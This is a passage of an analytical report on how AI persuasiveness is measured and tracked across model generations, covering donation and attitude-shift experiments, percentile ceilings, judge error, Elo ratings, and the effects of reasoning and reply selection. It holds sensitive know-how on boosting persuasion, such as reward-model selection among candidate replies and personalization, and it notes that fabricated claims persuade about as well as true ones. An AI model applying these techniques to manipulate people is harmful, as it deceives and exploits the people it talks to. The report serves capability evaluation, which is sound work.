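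Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. The abstract describes the AI as more than three times as effective, but these estimates give a ratio of about 2.7. The ratio is very uncertain because the canvassers' effect could have been anything from zero to 12.8 pence. The 10.8 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers is much more certain, with a 95% interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence. More people donated after talking with the AI, and those who donated gave more.

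This result matters for Google's manipulation CCL, which covers behaviour as well as belief. It contrasts with Google's policy experiments, where Gemini 3 Pro did not significantly affect donations. The task may explain part of the difference. Hackenburg's team gave its AI a strategy that earlier work had found effective for moving people to act, whereas Google's model argued about policy and the donation came afterwards. The stakes were also very low, as the bonus was only £1 and participants had just received it. The study tested only one AI model, so it can't show a trend.

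Most of the effect on attitudes did not last. In the follow-up survey, a median of five to ten months later depending on the study, the AI's average shift had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of its original size. The humans' effects had also faded substantially. Participants in the donation study received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, and those who had talked with the AI no longer gave detectably more. The researchers had not planned the follow-up in advance, and it covers only the people who answered, so the 1.9-point figure is less certain than the 12.9-point one.

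Immediate shifts are also much easier to track across model generations than lasting ones. Suppose a new model is 10% more persuasive than its predecessor, and individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, as in Ruth's study. The immediate gap between the models would be about 1.3 points, and each model would need about 1,900 participants for that gap to be twice its standard error. If the same 10% applied to the effect that remains months later, the gap would be 0.19 points, and each model would need nearly 90,000 participants who answered the follow-up. (Both sample sizes are this report's calculations.) No experiment described in this report has a follow-up sample close to that size. In practice, trends in persuasion scores therefore reflect what people say within minutes of the conversation, and nobody has shown that lasting effects grow at the same rate.

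### Why older studies can't simply be combined

When no single experiment covers enough generations, researchers can combine many small ones. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) did this for studies that compared AI directly with humans. Of 112 candidates published by May 2025, seven met its criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 separate estimates.

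They converted each result to Hedges' *g*, the difference between the AI's and the humans' average effects divided by the standard deviation, with a small correction for sample size. This puts results from a seven-point scale, a 101-point scale and a yes-or-no choice in the same unit. The overall *g* was 0.02, which was not a significant difference between AI and humans. With a standard deviation of 20 points, as in Ruth's study, this would be less than half a point.

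That average is compatible with the large AI lead in the 2026 study, because most of the 12 estimates come from much older models and shorter messages. It combines results from GPT-3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and from vaccination leaflets and live conversations. Chance explains only about a quarter of the variation among the estimates, so the studies were not all measuring the same effect.

A forecaster might sort the estimates by model instead, from GPT-3 through GPT-4 to Claude, and look for a rising line. But the type of study changed along with the models:

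| Model | Number of estimates | Form of persuasion | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 | 5 | All single messages of under 200 words | Propaganda, vaccination, policy |
| GPT-4 | 2 | Conversations | Politics |
| GPT-4 | 2 | Single longer messages | Health |
| Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | All conversations | A quiz, politics |

If the Claude estimates were higher than the GPT-3 ones, the cause could be better models or the use of conversations instead of short messages. No study in the set had GPT-3 hold a conversation or Claude write a single message, so we can't separate the two explanations. GPT-4 was tested in both formats, but its conversations were about politics and its single messages were about health, so a difference between them could come from either the format or the topic. The studies also measured different outcomes. Two of the GPT-3 estimates use people's ratings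 of how effective a vaccination message was, while one of the Claude estimates uses how often people followed the persuader's advice in a quiz.

Hölbling and colleagues found that neither the model, the form of the conversation nor the subject was significant on its own, but together the three accounted for about 82% of the variation between studies. They caution that the number of studies is small, and with only 12 estimates, several factors together can fit the data closely by chance. Adding newer studies would not be enough to separate the effect of the model from that of the conversation's form, because researchers now test new models almost entirely in conversation and rarely go back to GPT-3. Someone would have to test the old models in conversation while companies still offer them, or test the new models with the old design.

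## Why do percentile scores stall near the top?

From December 2024 on, OpenAI placed every model it named in its ChangeMyView results between the 80th and 90th percentiles. Persuasive ability may have stopped improving, or the models may have kept improving while their scores hardly moved. A percentile can't rise above 100, so even steady progress eventually produces smaller and smaller gains in the score.

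### From win rates to standard deviations

Suppose that every argument has a quality that we can express as a single number. Human arguments average 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and follow the bell-shaped normal distribution. The model's arguments have the same spread but average *d*. If we draw one argument from each side at random and subtract the human's quality from the model's, the result averages *d* and has a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The model wins whenever the result is above zero, so

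win rate = Φ(*d* ÷ √2)

where Φ is the normal cumulative probability, the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a given value. To convert a score into *d*, we run the formula backwards. For a score of 95%, the value with 95% of the distribution below it is 1.645, so *d* = 1.645 × √2 = 2.33.

| Win rate | *d*, the model's lead over the average human argument | Points gained from a further 0.1 of *d* |
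|---|---|---|
| 38% | −0.43 | 2.7 |
| 50% | 0 | 2.8 |
| 82% | 1.29 | 1.8 |
| 95% | 2.33 | 0.7 |
| 99% | 3.29 | 0.2 |

*Calculated here. OpenAI published no such conversion.*

The lower of GPT-3.5's two scores is 38%. Going from 38% to 82% adds 44 points and requires 1.73 standard deviations of improvement. Going from 82% to 95% adds 13 points and requires another 1.03 standard deviations, so each point requires about twice as much improvement. If a company's models started at 38% and improved by half a standard deviation per generation, their scores would be 38, 52, 66, 77, 87, 93 and 97%. The first step adds 14 points and the last adds 4, although the models improve equally each time.

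OpenAI's definition of superhuman persuasion also changed slightly. The o1 system card put it above the 95th percentile, and the o3-mini card (OpenAI, 2025) used the sign for "much greater than" the 95th percentile. If that meant the 99th percentile, the threshold rose by almost a full standard deviation, though the change may only have been typographical.

But compression at the top is probably not the main reason OpenAI's results stalled. GPT-4o scored 78% in September 2024. A model half a standard deviation better would have scored about 87%, a difference OpenAI's test could have detected. Outsiders might have missed it, because the published range of 80 to 90% is 0.62 standard deviations wide. But in OpenAI's head-to-head test of political messages, where scores near 50% leave plenty of room for a better model to score higher, o1 won only 53.3% of its comparisons with GPT-4o. That is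 a lead of 0.12 standard deviations, enough to raise a score of 82% to about 84%. The two tests used different material, but together they suggest that these models were close in ability. Compression would matter more for a model that was clearly better.

### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that the model's arguments vary in quality as much as human ones. If their standard deviation is *s* instead of 1, the win rate becomes Φ(*d* ÷ √(1 + *s*²)). If a company halved the spread in its model's quality without raising the average, a score of 82% would rise to 88%. That rise could look like a new generation's progress in persuasion, even though the model had only stopped writing its worst replies.

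The quality of human replies may not follow a normal distribution either. Perhaps most replies on a forum are ordinary and a few are brilliant. If 5% of human replies were five standard deviations better than the rest, a model would need to lead the ordinary replies by about 3.5 standard deviations, instead of 2.33, to score 95%. We can learn little from mid-range scores about whether such a group exists, so converting a high score into a lead depends heavily on the distribution we assume.

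### How often do judges get it wrong?

So far the better argument always wins, but real judges get tired, skim and have odd tastes. If they pick the worse argument with probability *e*, then

observed win rate = true win rate × (1 − *e*) + (1 − true win rate) × *e*

With an error rate of 10%, a model that was better every time would score 90%, so it could never reach a 95% mark. A model with an observed score of 82% would have a true score of 90%, since 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82. It would be only about half a standard deviation short of a true 95%, rather than the full one implied by 82%.

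OpenAI published no figure for how well its evaluators agreed, but other researchers have measured agreement about persuasiveness, often with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when judges always agree and 0 when they agree no more than by chance. Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, had seven crowdworkers judge each of 1,386 pairs of excerpts from debates on British politics. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?* (2026), people rated how persuasive images were, and the researchers turned the ratings into yes-or-no votes. *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales in Subjective Decisions* (2024) covers pairs of written justifications. Pauli, Augenstein and Assent (2024), in *Measuring and Benchmarking Large Language Models' Capabilities to Generate Persuasive Language*, asked three people with arts or humanities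 degrees which of two short texts used more persuasive language.

If two judges make independent errors at rate *e* on a two-way choice, their agreement (alpha) will be about (1 − 2*e*)², so we can use alpha to roughly estimate the ceiling on scores.

| Source | Alpha | Implied error rate | Highest possible win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson and colleagues | 0.19 | 28% | 72% |
| *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, all votes | 0.29 | 23% | 77% |
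| The same, without contested images | 0.50 | 15% | 85% |
| *Persuasiveness of Generated Free-Text Rationales* | 0.56 | 13% | 87% |
| Pauli and colleagues | 0.61 | 11% | 89% |

*The last two columns are calculated here and approximate, because most of these judges had more than two options.*

A score of 95% requires an alpha of at least 0.81, and none of these groups came close. Pauli's team had 15.9% of its annotations redone, partly because some pairs of judges agreed too little, so ordinary judges would probably have agreed less.

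The table is too pessimistic for a model that is far ahead, because judges make most of their mistakes on close pairs. In a trial for the study of written justifications, the judges agreed perfectly on five pairs that differed clearly in length and detail, but their agreement (alpha) was only 0.55 on five pairs of similar length. If o1 really scored in the high 80s, as Ars Technica reported, OpenAI's evaluators can't have made random errors more than about 12% of the time. Some disagreement isn't error, since an argument that persuades one person may not persuade another.

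Still, texts from ChangeMyView seem especially hard to judge. Pauli's team had language models rewrite texts from the forum to sound more persuasive, and checked whether most judges picked the rewritten version. The majority's choices matched the instructions no better than chance. Either the models had failed to improve the texts or the judges couldn't tell that they had. Pauli's team suspected that the jargon made the task harder for both the models and the judges.

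OpenAI's evaluators graded arguments one at a time, so both mistakes and inconsistent grades can affect the scores. Lees, Todd and Barranti (2023), in *Women, the intellectually humble, and liberals write more persuasive political arguments*, collected 597 arguments from American Democrats and Republicans and had about 30 people rate each one. The average ratings had a reliability of 0.83, where 1 is perfect. Averaging removes most of the noise, however, and by a standard formula the reliability of a single rating was only about 0.14. If OpenAI's grades had been that noisy, a model would have needed a lead of about 6 standard deviations to score 95%. OpenAI's rubric probably made its grades more consistent, but people outside the company can't tell by how much.

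The five-point scale may also have capped the percentile scores. If 10% of human replies were rated 5, a model whose replies were all rated 5 would score 90%, or 95% if OpenAI counted each tie as half a win.

Testers can easily reduce random error by adding judges. If three judges each err independently 10% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong only 2.8% of the time, which raises the ceiling from 90% to 97%. In the debate study, individual judges often disagreed, but the overall ranking hardly changed when Robinson and colleagues recalculated it from one group of judges at a time (left-leaning, centrist, male or female). Adding judges does not reduce a bias they all share, such as a preference for longer texts.

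### Which humans does the model have to beat?

A model's percentile also depends on who wrote the human arguments. It would fall if a tester replaced ordinary commenters with people whose arguments were one standard deviation better on average, and it would fall further if they were two standard deviations better.

| Model's lead over ordinary humans | Score against ordinary humans | Score against humans 1 SD better | Score against humans 2 SDs better |
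|---|---|---|---|
| 1.29 | 82% | 58% | 31% |
| 2.33 | 95% | 83% | 59% |
| 3.29 | 99% | 95% | 82% |

*Calculated here, assuming the same spread in every group.*

The same improvement adds 13 points against ordinary humans and 28 against the strongest group. Comparing models with better opponents therefore makes progress visible again, and is also more informative about a threshold such as OpenAI's old High level.

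Comparing a model with professional writers does not guarantee a harder test. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) reports that people rated GPT-3's vaccination messages higher than official American ones. Ratings also depend on the intended reader. Lees and his co-authors asked some writers to address their own party and others to address the opposing party, then had readers from the intended party rate the arguments. Ratings for these two groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, while ratings for male and female writers differed by at most 0.12. If a tester collected human arguments written for sympathetic readers one year and for hostile readers the next, the model's percentile could rise without any change in the model.

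In live text chat, researchers may already lack humans persuasive enough to compare with the models. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found an average AI effect of 13.9 points in their first two experiments, while the best individual human, a coached debater, had an estimated effect of 9.9. They estimated a less than 0.1% chance that a new persuader from any of the groups in those experiments would beat the AI's average. This put the models above the 99.9th percentile of persuaders, so a model that shifted opinion twice as much would have had practically the same percentile.

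Like the Zurich percentile, this one ranks people by their average success, so it isn't comparable with OpenAI's percentile for single replies.

Testers could handicap the model instead of looking for more persuasive people to compare it with. Hackenburg's team found that an AI limited to human speed and message length roughly tied with coached debaters. Testers could keep those limits fixed and see whether later models start to win, or tighten the limits until the two sides tie again. This would show whether models make better use of each sentence, but it would miss any advantage from writing more and faster, which models would still have in real use.

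### People who already agree

Measuring attitude shift doesn't require a human opponent, but the scale still stops at 100. Ruth began at 40, so she could move up by as much as 60 points, while someone who began at 95 could move up by only 5, however good the model's case was.

Suppose a third of a sample starts at 40 on a scale that ends at 100, a third at 75 and a third at 95. A model that would raise everyone by 15 points if the scale had no upper limit achieves shifts of 15, 15 and 5, an average of 11.7. A model twice as strong achieves 30, 25 and 5, an average of 20, which is only 71% higher. No model could shift this sample by more than 30 points on average.

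Published results partly fit this explanation. In the study of expert persuaders, the AI's lead over humans was 8.7 points among people near the 25th percentile of initial agreement and 3.7 points near the 75th. Hackenburg and colleagues thought limited room for change might explain part of the difference. Dalmiere and colleagues found a similar narrowing when they compared a model trained on persuasive arguments with one trained only on conspiracy websites. The difference in attitude change was 0.146 among people with low initial agreement and 0.019 among those with high agreement. But in the same experiment, GPT-4's advantage over a neutral text grew from 0.096 in the low-agreement group to 0.151 in the high-agreement group. Limited room can't explain that increase, so how a model's effect varies with people's initial views seems to depend on the model as well as on the scale.

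Responses at the ends of the scale do not always distort a study's conclusions. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, about 16% of final opinions were at one end or the other of a 0–10 scale. When the researchers left out people with extreme opinions, the effects remained significant and of similar size.

For current models, this limit is less serious than the ceiling on percentiles. A sample with an average starting score of 50 has room to rise by 50 points, and an AI effect of about 14 points uses little more than a quarter of that. The greater risk for a trend is that participants' initial views differ between studies. A forecaster should compare models on people with the same initial views, or report the shift separately for opponents, undecided people and supporters.

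### Ratings from contests between models

Chess players get ratings from playing one another, and AI researchers often rate models in the same way. The Bradley–Terry model gives each competitor a strength θ, and the probability that competitor *i* beats competitor *j* is

P(*i* beats *j*) = e^θᵢ ÷ (e^θᵢ + e^θⱼ)

Only the difference between the two strengths matters. Researchers choose the strengths that best fit all the recorded wins and losses. Many then convert them to the chess scale known as Elo, as in *HEART* (2026), a benchmark that ranks humans and models together on emotional support:

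Elo rating = 1500 + 400 × (θ − average θ) ÷ ln 10

On this scale, a 400-point gap means the stronger side's odds of winning are ten to one, according to *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French site where people vote between models.

The original Elo method updates ratings after each contest. In *Personalized Benchmarking* (2026), for example, the winner between two equally rated models gains 16 points and the loser drops 16, while a heavy favourite gains much less for winning. The final ratings depend on the order of the contests, so *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) also used Bradley–Terry, which fits the ratings to all the contests at once.

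These ratings help because models can be compared with each other as well as with humans. Suppose a model beats human writers 82% of the time, a lead of 263 Elo points. Its successor beats it 65% of the time, and each of the next two generations beats its predecessor at the same rate. A 65% win rate corresponds to a lead of 108 points, so the last model leads the humans by 586, which implies a win rate of about 97% against them. The win rates in the new comparisons are all near the middle of the scale, where small differences show up and judge error matters less.

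Comparisons between models can stay in that useful range for a long time. In *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), a test of marketing ideas, the best model would beat the lowest-ranked one only about 61% of the time. The test measured creativity rather than persuasion, but the result suggests that a new model will rarely beat its predecessor often enough for such comparisons to reach a ceiling.

However, Elo points do not give a unique measure of the distance to a threshold. Under Bradley–Terry, going from 38% to 82% takes 348 points, and going from 82% to 95% takes another 248, or 71% as many. Under the normal model above, the second step is only 60% as long as the first. The two curves are very similar in the middle but differ near the top, where researchers have the least data. Assuming steady progress on each scale, a forecaster would predict a later crossing date with Bradley–Terry than with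 the normal model.

Bradley–Terry also gives each competitor a single rating for all opponents and topics, so it would not show whether GPT models do better with one prompt and Claude models with another. Ratings also depend on who the judges are. In its o3-mini system card, OpenAI used Bradley–Terry to compare the safety of its models' answers, and o3-mini beat GPT-4o 73% of the time when testers judged their own conversations and 83% when their colleagues did.

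Researchers can adjust the ratings for known biases. In the French study, they included differences in length and formatting between answers in the statistical model, so that an answer would not be rated higher just for being long and full of headings. For persuasion, this adjustment could also remove real persuasive ability, because delivering more information seems to be one of the main ways AI changes minds.

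Winning a comparison may also reflect style more than substance. In the debate study, judges ranked all nine AI set-ups above all 13 human debaters, who were computer science students. Robinson and colleagues then ranked the same competitors by formal rules that tracked each side's claims and concessions, and a student came first. The judges' favourite, a version of GPT-4o with extra tools, fell to 13th. The formal ranking is also flawed, because each AI decided for itself whether it had conceded. Even if the AIs' arguments were weaker, poor reasoning doesn't make a convincing argument any less dangerous.

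Automated contests are cheaper but can measure persuasion even less directly. In *Measuring and Improving Persuasiveness of Large Language Models*, Singh, Singla and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark from pairs of similar tweets that the same company had posted but that had received different numbers of likes. The benchmark can compare new models quickly, but a person can like a tweet without changing any belief, perhaps because they already agreed with it.

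### Changed minds and money

A deeper problem is that percentiles and Elo ratings usually record which argument people call persuasive, which may not be the one that influences them most. During the COVID-19 pandemic, *The effects of short messages encouraging prevention behaviors* asked people to rate many public health messages, and several scored significantly higher than a standard one. It then tested four messages on new participants. All four increased people's intention to follow health guidance compared with no message, but none consistently did better than the standard message across three studies.

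A model could therefore rise from the 82nd to the 95th percentile without changing more minds. Attitude shift measures how much people's opinions change, and it remains meaningful after models overtake every human. It has the weaknesses described earlier, and it also doesn't show whether people will act on their new opinions.

Researchers disagree about how much that gap matters. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* reports, from 317 studies of 22 ways of varying a message, that the relative effectiveness of messages was strikingly similar whether measured by attitudes, intentions or behaviour. If the same held for AI, trends in attitude change would be a reasonable guide to trends in behaviour. But Hackenburg and colleagues point to earlier experiments in which AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated, and in which information-heavy conversations,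 which change opinions most, were less effective at getting people to take political action. The evidence on AI is more relevant here, so a forecaster interested in behaviour should measure behaviour separately.

Donations do this in a unit that everyone understands, and participants are less likely to give away money than a high rating just to please the researchers. But donations also have a ceiling. In the Save the Children experiment, nobody could give more than the £1 bonus, so persuasion could not increase the donation of someone who would have given all of it anyway. A larger bonus would raise the ceiling but cost more. Even then, a gift to a well-known charity would reveal little about how well a model could persuade someone to hand over their savings to a fraudster.

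## Does reasoning before answering make a model more persuasive?

Many current models can spend extra computation on thinking before they answer, which is called inference-time reasoning, and users or developers can often turn it up or down. If this makes a model more persuasive, its persuasion score will vary with the setting, and a trend across releases will depend on which setting researchers tested for each model.

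Suppose that an old model shifts opinion by 8 points without reasoning and 10 points with it, and that its successor manages 8.5 and 10.5. The new generation is half a point better. A forecaster who compared the old model without reasoning to the new one with it would see a gain of 2.5 points, five times too much. Scores could also jump between releases if the company raised the default setting or made long reasoning cheaper. (These figures are invented.)

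A model can use extra computation to reason privately before replying, write several replies and send the best one, search for facts, or plan a whole conversation.

### Private reasoning

Before answering Ruth, a reasoning model can write notes that she never sees. It might list her likely objections to the congestion charge and pick the argument that best fits what she has said. But a model that has weighed both sides may also hedge more in its reply. Chen and colleagues had their political conversations rated for strategy and found that people shifted less when the chatbot hedged or discussed trade-offs, though this is only a correlation.

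The obvious test is to have people talk to the same model with reasoning on and off, or at several effort levels. None of the human experiments described so far did this. Google's general statement about Gemini 3 Pro's Deep Think mode doesn't quantify any effect on persuasion.

The closest available comparison tests how well models persuade other models, not people. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025), one model argued for a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions that the listening model had answered correctly. Three of the persuading models could run with or without reasoning. When the listener saw only the finished argument, reasoning lowered the success rate by 8.7 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 points for Qwen3-32B, and raised it by 1.7 points for Hunyuan-7B.

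Zhao and his co-authors suspect that reasoning put conflicting material into the arguments. This is plausible because a model that reasons about a question with a correct answer may work out that it is arguing for the wrong one. Political opinions have no correct answer, so the drop in persuasiveness may not carry over to them.

But letting the listener also read the reasoning raised the success rate by about 21 points on average. The researchers then replaced the reasoning with other text to find out why.

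| What the listening model received | Share persuaded |
|---|---|
| The argument alone | 46.3% |
| The argument and the persuader's reasoning | 65.8% |
| The argument and meaningless padding of the same length | 62.3% |
| The argument and random text of the same length | 61.6% |
| The argument and its conclusion, repeated to the same length | 70.9% |
| The argument and another model's reasoning on the same question | 32.4% |

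Padding worked nearly as well as reasoning, and repetition worked better, so most of the 21-point gain came from length. A person would probably stop reading a page of random text. The gain is therefore better evidence of how language models read than of how reasoning persuades people.

Reasoning also made the listening models harder to persuade, by 3.4 points on average when they saw only the argument and by 10.4 when they saw the persuader's reasoning too. If a company tested each new persuader with its newest model as the listener, scores could fall because the listener had become harder to persuade.

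### Choosing the best of several replies

A model can also write several replies and send the one that a second model, called a reward model, predicts will be most persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the *Science* study with almost 77,000 participants, tested this method using a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would persuade the participant. At every turn, this reward model chose from at least 12 candidate replies in one experiment and from 20 in another.

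| Models | Change in attitude shift from choosing the best reply |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B and 405B, with basic conversational training | +2.32 points |
| GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 (at least 12 candidates) | −0.08 points, not significant |
| Two versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 (20 candidates) | +0.80 points |
| All the commercial models, averaged over both experiments | +0.63 points |

The smaller Llama model rose from about 6 points to about 9, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone with an open model and a good reward model could therefore catch up with a much larger system without waiting for a new release. They would need more than computing power, though, because the reward model had to be trained on tens of thousands of conversations with people.

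Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their replies were more alike, which left less to choose between. A simple formula shows why that matters:

gain ≈ *r* × *σ* × *m*

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of persuasiveness among the candidate replies, and *r* is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and the real effects. *m* is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. For a normal distribution, it is 1.63 for 12 draws, 1.87 for 20, and 2.51 for 100. If the replies are nearly identical, *σ* is close to zero and extra candidates help very little.

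The formula also implies that adding more candidates soon brings little further gain. Going from 12 to 100 candidates would raise the Llama gain from 2.3 points to about 3.6, and going from 20 to 100 would raise the commercial models' gain from 0.8 to about 1.1. The formula and these projections are not from the study, and they treat a whole conversation as one choice. A better reward model or more varied candidates could increase the gain more. The researchers consider their result a lower bound because their reward model chose only among replies written from the same prompt.

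The Zurich experiment can't add to this evidence, because it had no condition without selection among drafts.

### Searching for facts

Web access may not make a model much more persuasive, even though claim-rich conversations change opinions most. A model with search could look up traffic figures for Ruth's own city or find a study published last week. But it can produce claims without search, and the evidence suggests that true claims are not much more persuasive than false ones.

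In the contest with debaters and canvassers, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasion between groups, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants also seemed poor at spotting errors. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of inaccurate claims and people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. In the *Levers* study, telling a Llama model to use fabricated information produced an effect 0.7 points lower than the ordinary information prompt did, a difference that could be chance.

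None of this tests search directly. That would require comparing the same persuader with and without web access. OpenAI's deep research tool was built around search, but its published ChangeMyView range is too wide to show a modest gain. Search may matter more when people check what they hear, or when the model needs recent information.

A model could also look up the person it is talking to. The *Levers* study approximated this by giving models participants' initial opinions, their reasons for them and, in some conditions, details such as age and party. Personalization added 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. These experiments were about politics, though, and personalization might help a fraudster much more, for example one who knew someone's bank and the names of their children.

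### Planning a conversation

Reasoning should be most useful when a persuader has to plan ahead, such as by asking what worries the listener before choosing which facts to mention. In the *Levers* study, GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. But a conversation also contains more words and claims, so planning may not explain the difference.

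*Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) bases its test on Bayesian persuasion, a branch of game theory about how someone influences a rational listener by choosing what information to reveal. Each model tried to raise another model's support for a claim, measured on a seven-point scale. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 raised support by 0.23 points in one turn and 1.27 over three, the best result in both cases. GPT-4o raised it by 0.06 and 0.62.

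GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had a gain that grew about tenfold over several turns, compared with five and a half times for DeepSeek-R1. Such growth is therefore not unique to reasoning models, and it does not show that reasoning helps over several turns. The two models also differ in much more than reasoning, and the researchers did not test DeepSeek-R1 with its reasoning switched off.

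The listener in those tests was always Llama-3.1-8B. When Cheng and You replaced it, the pattern nearly disappeared.

| Listening model | DeepSeek-R1's gain in one turn | Gain over three turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.23 | 1.27 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.48 | 1.81 | 1.2 |

*The ratios are calculated here.*

The choice of listener could matter more than the choice of persuader. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters and no training in persuasion gained 1.21 points in one turn against Mistral-7B, five times what DeepSeek-R1 gained against Llama-3.1-8B. To check their set-up, Cheng and You had 45 people read transcripts and judge the listening model's decisions. The results support the claim that the listener updated its views in a reasonable direction, but they don't show that a person in the listener's place would have moved as far, because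 nobody tried to persuade the 45 people.

### A listener that no one resembles

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compares the same game played with a bot and with people, and shows that results from an artificial listener can be badly misleading. Companies will be tempted to use model listeners to track persuasion across generations because they are cheap and available at any hour.

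The persuader has to get a listener to choose a particular one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows all nine facts about the proposals, and the listener is missing four. Revealing two particular facts wins the game, but revealing all the facts makes the listener choose a different proposal. In the hidden version, the persuader must first find out what the listener knows and wants. In the revealed version, that information is on the screen.

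OpenAI's reasoning model o3 competed with human persuaders in three experiments. The target in the first experiment was a bot that followed fixed rules of rational choice and volunteered no information. The targets were people playing an assigned role in the second experiment and people acting on their own values in the third.

| Listener | o3, hidden | Humans, hidden | o3, revealed | Humans, revealed |
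|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People in an assigned role | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

*Share of games in which the listener chose the persuader's proposal.*

A developer who tested o3 only against the bot in the hidden game would have concluded that it was very poor at persuasion. But o3 persuaded people at least as well as human persuaders did, although the differences in the hidden games could be due to chance, and the last row includes only 23 hidden and 18 revealed games for o3. Moore and colleagues also applied the bot's rules to o3's hidden games with role-playing people, and found that the bot would have chosen o3's proposal in only 2% of them.

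Unlike the bot, people helped o3 because they could volunteer what they wanted and go along with the persuader when two proposals seemed equally good to them. o3 asked them few questions and revealed more than twice as many facts per game as the human persuaders did, so its success seems to have come from supplying a lot of information rather than from careful planning. The experiment did not include a version of o3 without reasoning, so it can't show whether reasoning made any difference.

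An artificial listener can thus overrate a persuader if it responds too strongly to length, or underrate one if it doesn't respond to things that persuade people. This error probably changes as persuaders change, which matters because a forecaster needs the slope of the trend more than its level. For example, a new model that writes longer answers would gain more with a length-biased listener than with people, and the measured trend would be too steep. Anthropic's finding that its models' ratings of arguments correlated poorly with people's opinion changes also suggests that artificial listeners can misjudge persuasiveness. A company could still use them to find prompts worth testing on people.

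### Little gain, or tests that could not show one?

OpenAI's results are the longest comparison between reasoning and non-reasoning models. The reasoning models o1-preview and o1 scored close to GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model, both on ChangeMyView and in the head-to-head test of political messages.

Reasoning may add little to persuasion. GPT-4o could already write a fluent short persuasive message, which is not a hard problem in the way a mathematical proof is. The head-to-head scores were also far enough below the maximum that a ceiling could not have hidden a gain. Experiments with people are consistent with this explanation. Grok 4, which reasons before it answers, was the least persuasive model in Chen's November experiment. In the *Levers* study, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which has no separate reasoning stage, had the largest effect of the leading commercial models, at 11.8 points.

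On the other hand, reasoning had little opportunity to help in OpenAI's tests, because the model wrote a single text for a stranger and couldn't ask questions or respond to objections. OpenAI's reasoning models did much better than GPT-4o in the games, which required several turns. But GPT-4.5, which doesn't reason before answering, won the codeword game about as often as the reasoning model o3-mini, so general ability or training could also explain those results.

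The evidence suggests that reasoning makes short political messages and chats only slightly more persuasive. Differences in training can easily hide this effect. Two versions of GPT-4o in the *Levers* study differed by 3.5 points, more than the gain from choosing among a dozen replies. The tests so far provide almost no evidence about fraud that unfolds over weeks, or negotiations in which one wrong remark ends the conversation. A forecaster should therefore not predict a large gain from reasoning, but should allow for a jump if developers start to test long interactions.

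### What waiting costs

Extra thinking takes time, which may make a model less persuasive in live chat. An AI limited to human speed and message length lost its lead over coached debaters, but the researchers changed speed and length together, so we don't know the effect of delay alone.

A rough calculation gives an idea. The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37 and was 4.2 points less persuasive. Assume that the number of claims explains the whole loss and that its effect is logarithmic. Now suppose that a model which normally sends six replies in 14 minutes thinks for an extra 30 seconds before each one. In the same 14 minutes it would send about five replies, with about 30 claims, and lose roughly 0.7 points. That would cancel the average gain that the commercial models got from choosing among several replies. (This estimate is not from the study.)

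The loss depends on how long people are willing to stay. Participants who talked with the slowed AI stayed for about as many turns as the others, but they were being paid. Some experiments also limit how long a conversation or a pause can last. Chen and colleagues moved participants on after 500 seconds. The platform in the debater study ended any conversation in which one side was inactive for four minutes, so a model that thought for five minutes would have been cut off before it replied.

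Designers can avoid much of the delay. A 294-word reply takes more than a minute to read, and the model could use that time to prepare its next reply. It could also write its candidate replies in parallel. Nobody is waiting for a post, email or advertisement, so reasoning may help an influence campaign more than it helps a live chatbot.

### What a decisive experiment would hold fixed

An experiment could separate how much reasoning helps persuasion from how much the added wait hurts it by randomly assigning people to three groups, all talking to the same version of the same model.

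| Group | Reasoning | Wait before each reply |
|---|---|---|
| A | Off | None added |
| B | Off | As long as in group C |
| C | On | However long the reasoning takes |

The difference between C and B is the effect of reasoning, and the difference between B and A is the effect of delay. The difference between C and A is the combined effect, which is what a user would get in practice. The prompt, topics, number of turns, web access and participants' initial views should be the same in every group, and each reply should come from a single draft. Researchers would also need to run a version with a fixed reply length to learn whether reasoning improves the arguments or only makes them longer. They could then add search and planning separately to measure the effect of each.

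Researchers comparing effort settings would have to check that the setting changed how much the model reasoned. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) reports that high and low effort settings produced reasoning of almost the same length on arithmetic problems. In the forced-choice test in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), raising the effort level on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 increased the share of answers with reasoning from zero to only 21.8%.

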